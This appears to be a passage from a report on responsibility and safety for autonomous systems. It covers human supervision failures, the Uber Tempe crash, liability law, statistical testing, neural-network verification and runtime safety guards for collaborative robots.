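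The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the underlying problem in factories and power stations long before machine learning was common. Designers automate a process because they regard people as unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't automate. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains that these tasks may be an arbitrary collection that doesn't add up to a sensible job. The operator mostly watches, but has to take over when the system fails. She gets little practice, and may first use her skills in an emergency that was too difficult for the machine. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) puts first Bainbridge's point that the operator's contribution becomes more crucial as the system becomes more advanced.

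Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes of the kind that police record per million miles, according to the insurance institute's study. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is one crash every 39,000 hours, or nearly 20 years of full-time work. A human supervisor would also see near misses, but would spend almost all of that time watching the car drive properly.

### How well people supervise

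People are bad at this kind of watching. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked military trainees to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and respond whenever it made a double jump, which happened 12 times in each half hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. The task was duller than driving, but the double jumps were far more frequent than a good robotaxi's mistakes.

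Drivers can also fail to intervene while watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers spent about half an hour in a car that steered and braked very reliably but needed supervision. Then the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond. Of the 76 drivers who had received instructions about the system's limits or reminders to pay attention, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object. With so few drivers, the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 39%. Most also had their hands on the wheel. They seem to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle, which a camera that tracks a driver's gaze would not have detected.

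Drivers who do respond need time. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of people taking back control from an automated car and found that they took about 2.7 seconds on average. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 85 metres in that time. Times varied widely, and people took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road.

More time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans to rate without time pressure, along with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

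Training people about AI may not be enough to keep its errors from misleading them. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and advice from a chatbot. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to assess such advice critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors given sound advice. The trial was small and used written cases, so we can't use it to estimate how many real patients would be harmed.

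The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. This weakens the case for having a human supervise a system that has become safer than people. But the experiments mostly measured average performance, and a supervisor who lowered the average slightly could still be worth having if she stopped a rare disaster that the machine would have missed.

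### The moral crumple zone

Even if a supervisor prevents little harm, she gives people someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident she had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

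One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but years of reliable automation had given them little practice in flying by hand at that height. Much of the public discussion treated the crash simply as pilot error.

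### What happened in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving software, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and published its findings in November 2019.

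| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as unknown and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow down |

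Uber's car was travelling at roughly 44 miles per hour when it first detected the pedestrian, about 110 metres away, so it had ample room to stop. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it never registered that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians outside a crossing.

The one-second delay was deliberate. Uber had added it to prevent needless emergency braking, and during that second the software checked the hazard while the supervisor was meant to take over. Nothing told her that the second had begun. The car still had about 22 metres to go and was travelling at 19.2 metres per second. Full braking at 7 metres per second squared would have given an impact speed of:

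√(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 7.8 metres per second, or about 17 miles per hour

This leaves out the short time brakes take to act. The car actually hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic braking while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter with that system on, and the car avoided the collision in 17 of them.

Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone. According to the NTSB, she looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, including most of the last six seconds, and looked up about one second before the impact. She has said she was only listening to the show. The investigators found that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

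The investigators also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its supervisors and a failure to deal with their complacency, all of which they traced to an inadequate safety culture. The company had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and it seldom checked the recordings from the cameras facing the supervisors. Other factors they listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the state's lax oversight of testing.

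Only Vasquez was punished. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the death by doing her job. But Uber had given one person a task that people are known to do badly, and had hardly checked whether she was doing it. Its engineers had also built in a delay that relied on her to intervene. Tempe did not involve a responsibility gap, because several people had been careless, although prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

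### Control without a person at the wheel

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, explain that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the process without controlling it. They propose two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

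The first is tracking, which means that the system has to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One of their examples of failure is an image classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies. It was detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar fault, since it partly detected doctors' suspicions instead of the disease.

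The second condition, tracing, is that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who helped to design or use it. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. She can be responsible because of a decision she made well before the accident, as a drunk driver is. Designers also have a duty to make it reasonably easy for users to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do.

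Uber's car failed the tracking condition because its software did not account for pedestrians away from crossings, although the reason not to hit someone is the same wherever they cross. Responsibility traces partly to Vasquez, and also to whoever approved the delay and removed the second supervisor, since they were better placed than Vasquez to know how much the design depended on her.

Neither condition requires anyone in the car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control without tracking the operator's reasons, as long as it tracks the relevant reasons of others, such as its designers or legislators. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat could therefore pass where Uber's supervised car failed. The conditions don't settle whose reasons are relevant. When a car passes a cyclist, the passenger, the cyclist and the company may all want something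 different, and people who disagree about whose wishes should count will also disagree about whether the car is under control. A system can also be under full human control and still serve a bad purpose.

### Who pays

The law can require someone to pay for an injury without establishing who was to blame. Königs makes the same distinction in moral terms, noting that it may be fair to make someone pay for damage even if she did nothing blameworthy.

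The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules, even if they injure someone years later. The new directive counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the injured person has shown that it is likely.

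The directive deals with Matthias's lift almost directly. Courts must take account of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, and the preamble states that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. Makers can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, unless the country concerned has removed this defence. Suppose a robot arm sold in 2027 strikes a worker who was crouching to tie a shoe. The defence should fail, because the Munich researchers published that weakness in 2026. It is more likely to succeed for a fault that no one has yet described, and philosophers also find it hardest to say who is to blame for such faults.

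In 2025 the European Commission announced plans to withdraw a companion proposal that would have made it easier to sue people for careless use of AI. Claims based on fault therefore remain mostly a matter for national law.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes who can be prosecuted. The government aims to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027. When an approved car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. She must take over if the car prompts her to, but it must give her enough time and cope safely if she doesn't respond. A company is responsible for each approved car, and the regulator can fine the company or suspend the approval. Withholding safety information from the regulator or giving it false information is a crime. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays anyone the car injures and can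 then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Suppose such a car kills a road worker, and the company has been careful and honest. The insurer pays the family, the user goes home, and quite possibly nobody faces charges. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate accidents to learn from them, not to establish blame. This is a sensible way to find faults and compensate people, but the family may still want the company to tell them what happened and why, which on Kiener's view it owes them. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, treats the responsibility gap as several problems. As Da Silva explains, one of them is that people cannot get reasons for what a system did, and an insurance payment doesn't supply those reasons.

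The user's protection covers only approved cars that are driving themselves. In a British trial of an unapproved prototype, the safety driver is still legally the driver, so someone in Vasquez's position could still face prosecution.

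## What can testing and proof show before deployment?

Whether a maker was careless depends partly on what it could have found out before launch. Testing can show that a driverless car seldom crashes, but showing that it seldom kills anyone takes more driving than a test fleet can manage. Mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, but only for properties that someone can define exactly, which excludes "detects every pedestrian". Makers therefore have to combine several kinds of partial evidence, and they can combine it wrongly.

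### How long must it run without failing?

Analysis alone can seldom establish that a learned controller is safe, as Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Foundations of Responsible AI*, point out, so engineers rely on statistics and field tests. The simplest test is to run the system for a long time and see whether it fails. Suppose dangerous failures happen independently and at a steady rate of R per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−Rn). A tester who wants confidence C that the true rate is below R has to choose n so that a system with rate R would get through without failing with a probability of only 1 − C:

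e^(−Rn) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C) / R

For 95% confidence, the system has to run without failure for about three times the average gap between failures at the limit, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. The 95% means that a system exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in 20, not that a system that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

The formula works for miles as well as hours. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) used a nearly identical one to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as American drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death (2.996 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Reported injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same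 fleet could show that it matched that rate in two months if it injured nobody. Waymo has driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, but that total covers years of service and many versions of its software.

For the robot arm, performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3 million hours of operation without such a failure, which is 342 years for one robot cell or about four months for a thousand cells.

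These calculations are valid only if the test exposure resembles real use. An engineer on a system safety mailing list suggested that 100 cars could match the human crash rate within a year. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added the condition that the cars must encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers. A million miles on dry, empty roads would satisfy the formula but show very little about safety in real use.

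### What one failure or one update does to the sum

If the system fails once during the test, the tester needs more exposure. The chance of seeing at most one failure is e^(−Rn) × (1 + Rn), and this falls to 5% when Rn is 4.74. The table gives the exposure needed for 95% confidence for each number of failures allowed.

| Failures during the test | Value of Rn | Miles to match 1.09 deaths per 100 million | Hours to show one dangerous failure per million |
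|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.51 | 964 million | 10.5 million |

The tester has to choose the permitted number of failures before the test begins. If the tester plans for none but moves to the second row after a failure, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit gets a second opportunity to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

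A test that permits no failures also rejects many good systems. A car half as deadly as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a car that is 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive to have an 80% chance of being shown to be safer. The answer was 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the fleet of 100. A car only 5% safer would have to drive 215 billion miles.

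A software update can undo much of this work, because the formula assumes that the failure rate stays the same. If a new version may behave differently, a strict tester has to restart from zero. Suppose the fleet of 100 cars gets new software every month and drives about 1.8 million miles between updates. Even a month without a death would show only that the death rate is below 164 per 100 million miles, about 150 times the human rate. Engineers usually want to count some of the evidence from the previous version, which is reasonable if they can show that the change was small. That is hard to show for a network, since retraining can alter every parameter.

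### What simulation leaves out

Most test miles are uneventful, and simulation saves time by skipping them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child runs out from between parked cars once in every 100,000 miles. A tester simulates 3,000 such encounters, varying the speed, distance and light, and the car never kills the child. By the same formula, the chance of a death in an encounter like this is below about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The contribution to the death rate is then at most:

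(1 / 100,000 encounters per mile) × (1 / 1,000 deaths per encounter) = 1 death per 100 million miles

Showing the same thing with real driving would take about 300 million miles. For a full estimate, testers repeat the simulations for each kind of encounter and add up the results. They can reduce the number of runs further by making rare conditions common, for example by putting fog in half the simulations and then giving those runs less weight.

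All of this depends on how often each situation occurs on real roads, which a simulator cannot measure. If children run out five times as often as assumed where the cars will drive, the limit rises to five deaths per 100 million miles. Simulation also covers only the situations the tester thought of. An unlisted hazard that occurred once every 50 million miles and was always fatal would add two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate for all causes together. Simulating more children would never reveal it. Scenario tests on a closed track have the same two weaknesses, although the physics is real.

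The simulated world can also differ from the real one in ways that affect the result. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, describes a learned checker that researchers tested on generated and real video of the same tasks. Its accuracy differed by eight percentage points between the two, and the researchers attributed this to flaws in the generated video. Testing overstates how well a robot performs if the robot succeeds in simulation where it would fail in reality.

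One method in the survey corrects for this by pairing a small number of real trials with simulated ones and shifting the simulated estimate by the average difference. This makes good use of scarce real trials, but it corrects only the average, and Wan and colleagues note that the correction would have to be recalculated after retraining.

### Proving a property of a small network

Three thousand simulated encounters check 3,000 inputs. Formal verification can check every input in a range, including those nobody thought to try.

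Imagine a tiny network that sets the speed of a robot arm from the position of a person nearby. Its input x is how far the person stands to the right of the arm in metres, with negative numbers for the left. It has two hidden nodes, a and b. Each uses a common function called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

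speed = a + b

The goal is to prove that the arm never moves faster than 1.5 metres per second while x is between −1 and 1. The simplest method passes the range through the network one layer at a time. If x is between −1 and 1, then a and b are each between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. Because 2 is above the limit, the method can't prove that the arm stays within it, even though no input produces a sum of 2. The method treats a and b as unrelated, when one of them is always zero.

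Splitting the range solves the problem. For x between 0 and 1, b is zero and a is at most 1, so the speed is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, a is zero and b is at most 1, so the speed is again at most 1. Together the two halves cover every input, which proves the property.

A cleverer method avoids the split by keeping track of x. When x is between −1 and 1, a is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and b is never above the line (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1 for every x, so the speed can't exceed 1.

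If the limit were 0.8 metres per second, neither method could prove the property, because it would be false. A tool searching for a counterexample would find x = 1, where the speed is 1 metre per second. An engineer can check this by running the network once on that input.

Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks. Each ReLU has two possible states, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their method, also called Reluplex, split a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary and could often ignore most of the ReLUs.

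### Proofs about a collision-avoidance system

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that determines when unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers had replaced a very large table of instructions with 45 networks that took up about a thousandth of the space. Each network had 300 hidden nodes, at a time when specialised tools could handle only 10 to 20. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course.

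Each of these proofs concerns a single output of a network, so it doesn't show that the aircraft avoid each other. In an actual encounter, the network gives a new instruction every second and the aircraft takes time to turn. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore studied the networks and the flight together. They started from every situation in which the two aircraft are dangerously close, meaning less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same height. They then worked backwards one second at a time, rounding positions and speeds to a grid, and used the networks to find which earlier situations could have led there. If the search reached a situation in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart, the system had failed to keep them separated.

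The researchers made the problem easy by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed. They still found collisions, whether the system used the original networks or the rounded version, but they could prove the rounded version safe with tighter limits on the speed of the aircraft using it. Every proof about single outputs remained correct, but a maker would have been wrong to treat those proofs as showing that the system avoided collisions.

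### How far the proofs reach now

Researchers compare verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 sets. The 2026 winner settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108. Tools had under two minutes for each ACAS Xu problem, some of which originally took days.

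The 94% says little about how many real safety questions the tools could answer. Participants vote on which problems go in the main track, and a deliberately simple tool settled 46% of them. The problems also tend to involve small networks or very small changes to the input:

- The largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems alter only a single pixel.
- In a set of problems for indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees.
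- The object detector is a cut-down version of a well-known one, and it works on images of 52 by 52 pixels. It passes if at least one of its boxes still finds the object after the image changes slightly.

Larger changes are much harder to cover with a proof. One image classifier in the competition sorts small photographs into ten classes and gets 84% of them right. When every colour value may shift by up to 2 steps out of 255, it provably still gets 66% right. A similar network, trained to withstand shifts of 8 steps, gets 57% right on unchanged photographs and provably 35% under shifts of that size. A dirty lens or a low sun changes an image far more than these shifts do.

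The tools also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 955 wrong or unsupported answers from one new entry, which had a bug in how it reported counterexamples, 94 from the tool that came fourth, and one from the winner. Running the network easily exposes a false counterexample, but a false proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a real counterexample. The organisers therefore include artificial problems whose answers they know, and they eventually want each tool to supply a proof that others can check. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, while a real network rounds its numbers, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof might fail when the network runs.

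### What nobody can write down

Even a perfect verification tool can only prove a property that someone has stated precisely. "The arm stays at least 50 centimetres from the person" is easy to state because it compares two positions, but "the camera network recognises every person" can't be stated in the same way because nobody can define a person in terms of pixels.

A tool can prove that the network's answer stays the same for all images very close to a given photograph. This is a useful defence against small disturbances, but it covers only those nearby images. Even if someone proved the property around every person that the Munich team's network detected, a worker in a new suit would still be outside all of those ranges. If the network misses a person in the original photograph, the proof shows only that it also misses them in the nearby images.

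One way to cover more images in a proof is to generate them with a second network. In a set of competition problems that Ladner and colleagues describe, this kind of generator draws pictures of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for the distance and four that vary the surroundings. The task is to prove that the network being checked, which estimates the distance from the picture, gives estimates close to the true distance across a range of these numbers. Changes in distance and surroundings are closer to what a driver cares about than changes to pixels. But the proof covers only pictures the generator can draw, and these may not include everything a camera might see.

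Written safety standards have a similar gap. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, concluded that it was not yet possible to turn such standards into formal specifications that a tool could check. They also found that most standards covered autonomy and uncertainty barely or not at all. An engineer can work around part of this by proving that the arm stops in time *if* the detector reports the person's position to within ten centimetres, and then using statistics to estimate how often the detector is that accurate.

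### Four kinds of checker

Makers also use many checks that are weaker than proof. Wan and colleagues define a verifier as anything that scores a robot's behaviour, whether a person, a program or another network. They sort verifiers by who or what makes the judgment.

| Who or what judges | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person | An operator watches and takes over before the robot does something dangerous | Cases where people disagree or make mistakes, which researchers seldom measure |
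| A written rule or proof | A program calculates everywhere the arm could reach and checks for obstacles | Anything outside the rule, and errors in the measured positions or the model of how the robot moves |
| A separate learned model | A model watches a video and judges whether the robot succeeded | Situations unlike its training data |
| The robot's own network | An alarm sounds when the network's predictions are unstable | Failures that resemble normal behaviour |

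The survey's main conclusion, which is an interpretation of the field rather than a measurement, is that the checks that need the fewest resources and are easiest to repeat tend to be the least trustworthy. Written rules are a partial exception. They need few resources to apply and can give the strongest guarantees, but only if the exact position of everything is known. A simulator provides that information directly, but on a factory floor it comes from sensors and often from another learned system.

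Checks of the same kind can also differ in quality. One method in the survey builds a safety filter from a mathematical function that, if exact, would keep a robot out of danger whatever it tried to do. A neural network approximates this function, and the guarantee holds only if someone separately verifies the approximation. The original experiments did not include this verification, though a later team supplied a way to do it. Learned judges can make more basic errors. Researchers found that leading AI models sometimes reported that a robot had opened a drawer when it had failed to.

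Checking whether a robot finished its task is a poor substitute for checking whether it was safe. Wan and colleagues report that, across benchmarks that measure the two separately, robots that complete more tasks are not safer. A robot can put a box on the shelf and brush against a worker on the way, and a rule based only on where the box ends up will count this as a success.

A check is less reliable as evidence when developers have also trained the robot to score well on it, because training rewards any behaviour that the check wrongly approves. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the robot before and after training with a separate panel of verifiers that were not used in training. If the training score rises by 20 points and the panel's by only 5, only a quarter of the improvement has independent support. They found that nobody has yet systematically measured how large this error is for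 learned robot verifiers. Until someone does, a safety score from a verifier used in training deserves little weight.

### Putting the evidence together

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a broad claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and lists the assumptions that connect them, so that critics can see exactly where they disagree.

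Suppose an arm like the one in Munich has a camera network and a motion detector, and its maker claims at most one dangerous failure per million hours. If people approach three times an hour, the two detectors together may miss only one approach in 3 million. Testing that directly would take about 9 million approaches without a miss. The maker could instead argue as follows, again with invented numbers.

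| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stops in time once either detector responds | A proof from speeds and distances, and brake tests | Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second, and the brakes stay in good order |
| The camera network misses at most 1 approach in 3,000 | 9,000 staged approaches without a miss | The staged approaches resemble real ones, and the software does not change |
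| The motion detector misses at most 1 approach in 1,000 | 3,000 staged approaches without a miss | The staged approaches resemble real ones |
| The two detectors fail independently | They work in different ways | No posture, clothing or lighting defeats both |

Multiplying 1/3,000 by 1/1,000 gives one miss in 3 million approaches, so 12,000 tests appear to show what would otherwise take 9 million. However, each of the two test results holds at 95% confidence, which guarantees only 90% confidence that both hold.

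The argument depends most on the fourth claim, which has the weakest evidence. Suppose that in one approach out of 100,000, a worker crouches behind a box and stays so still that both detectors miss them. The true rate would then be at least 30 times the limit. The 12,000 tests would have only about an 11% chance of including such a case, even if the testers staged approaches exactly as they happen in the plant. A critic of this claim should ask for tests of postures likely to defeat both detectors, which would be far more informative than another 12,000 ordinary approaches.

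An argument can also fail because good evidence supports the wrong claim, as when proofs about single ACAS Xu instructions are treated as proof that aircraft stay apart. An assumption may also be false from the start, as was Uber's assumption in Tempe that its supervisor would be watching the road. Other assumptions become false later. If the plant changes its shifts and workers start to run past the arm, the proof about stopping distances is still valid but no longer applies to them. Someone has to watch for such changes as long as the arm is in use.

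The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, and this can affect what they look for. In 2006 a Nimrod aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had been completed not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for more than 30 years.

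## Can a simple verified guard make an unverified learner safe?

A simple guard can make an unverified learner safe against a particular hazard if it can measure that hazard without the learner's help and has a safe action to fall back on. Engineers put this runtime guard, a separate and much simpler component, between the learner and the motors. They prove that the guard never passes on an unsafe command, so they no longer have to prove anything about the learner. Factory robots often meet both conditions, because a laser scanner can measure the distance to a person and the arm can stop, but cars and walking robots often don't.

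### One cycle of the guard

Suppose a learned planner moves a robot arm while a laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The planner proposes a movement, such as swinging left at 1.0 metre per second.
2. The scanner reports that the nearest person is 1.5 metres away.
3. The guard calculates how much distance the arm needs at the proposed speed, which in this example is 1.21 metres.
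4. Because 1.5 is more than 1.21, the guard passes the command to the motors.
5. If the person had been only 1.0 metre away, the guard would have substituted a slower movement or a stop.

Developers can make the planner as complicated as they like and retrain it every week, because the safety argument doesn't depend on it.

The calculation has to cover the time the arm takes to brake. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a filter that predicts the smallest distance between the person and the robot during braking. It checks that distance instead of the current one, since the two may get much closer before the robot stops. The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant for that short time, and a fixed margin has to allow for any sudden change of pace.

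### How far away is far enough?

The usual formula for the required distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. In 2025 ISO moved most of that specification into its main standard for robot cells, where a binding annex now covers the separation distance. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compare the old and new editions. The protective separation distance is:

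S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the reaction time, T_s is the stopping time and S_s is the stopping distance. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches in before the sensor detects it, and the two Z terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The 1.21 metres in the example break down as follows.

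| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Arm's movement before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Arm's movement while braking | 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 | 0.15 |
| Intrusion allowance | | 0.20 |
| Uncertainty about the person's position | | 0.10 |
| Uncertainty about the arm's position | | 0.02 |
| Total | | 1.21 |

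The person's walking accounts for more than half of the distance. If the arm always brakes at the same rate, the formula for this example reduces to 0.48 + 0.58v + 0.15v², where v is the arm's speed. At half speed the arm needs only 0.81 metres, so a guard can slow it in stages and stop it only when someone comes very close.

The required distance is only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it. The standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second applies when nothing measures the person's speed, and according to DGUV it also applies to the three-dimensional zones that newer sensors monitor. Researchers sometimes use less cautious values. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small, and calculates a distance of 0.35 metres, which would be 0.53 metres at the standard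 speed. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example in which a robot moving at 5 metres per second stops in a tenth of a second and travels 5 centimetres. With steady braking it would travel 25 centimetres, which would raise the required distance from 0.24 to 0.44 metres, before adding the allowances for the sensor.

The right numbers can also change while the robot is in use. If brake wear increases the arm's stopping time from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the required distance grows from 1.21 to 1.63 metres, and a guard that still uses the old figure will pass commands it should block. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), weaker brakes, a slower reaction and less certain sensing together raise the distance from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres, and the brakes account for 0.70 metres of the increase. Someone therefore has to keep measuring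 the stopping time for as long as the robot is in use.

### Where the guarantee ends

A proof about the guard takes the measured distance as given. Suppose the plant replaces the laser scanner with a learned detector, so that the arm can keep working when a cart goes past. The detector misses one encounter with a person in 10,000, and there are 20 encounters an hour:

20 × 1/10,000 = 0.002 missed encounters per hour

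That is one every 500 hours, or 2,000 times the limit of one per million hours for performance level d. When the detector misses someone, the guard correctly calculates from the detector's output that nobody is near, and lets the arm continue at full speed. Some missed people will be out of the arm's path and won't be hit, but the protective stop has still failed each time.

To stay within the limit, the detector could miss at most one encounter in 20 million. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 60 million encounters without a miss. With the guard, the plant no longer has to verify the planner, but it has to verify the detector instead, which is no easier.

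One solution is to let the learned system advise engineers but give it no control over stopping the robot. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, tried this in two working robot cells. A laser scanner stopped the robot as before. A camera with a learned network recorded where people walked over several shifts, and software used the recordings to recommend a new safety zone, which an engineer reviewed. A mistake by the network could lead to a poor recommendation but couldn't prevent the scanner from stopping the robot, and the companies would not have allowed the camera otherwise.

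### A guard with machine-checked proofs

In *LeanSafeHRC*, Rashid (2026) wrote a guard for collaborative robots in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The guard assigns one of four risk levels, each with its own action, based on the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether anyone is present and whether there is an emergency signal.

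| Risk level | Action |
|---|---|
| Safe | Continue |
| Warning | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved that for every possible input the guard chooses an action that its policy permits. The guard lets the robot continue without restriction only when the risk level is "safe", and it never intervenes more than the policy requires. The proofs apply to the same code that runs, so nobody has to rewrite a verified model as ordinary software, which is a common source of error.

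He then ran the guard on seven situations from an imagined assembly task. It let the robot continue in two, slowed it in two, and triggered a protective stop in two and an emergency stop in one, all as intended. The guard has not yet run on a physical robot or with live sensor data.

The theorems are modest. They hold for any thresholds an engineer enters, even one that stops the arm only when a person is one centimetre away, so the engineer has to work out a sensible stopping distance separately. In one of the seven situations, nobody is present and the guard lets the robot continue. If a detector missed a worker, the guard would receive the same input, and the arm could hit the worker without contradicting any theorem. The guard has so few rules that careful testing would probably have found most mistakes, so the method should be more valuable for guards with complicated rules.

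### Training the learner together with its guard

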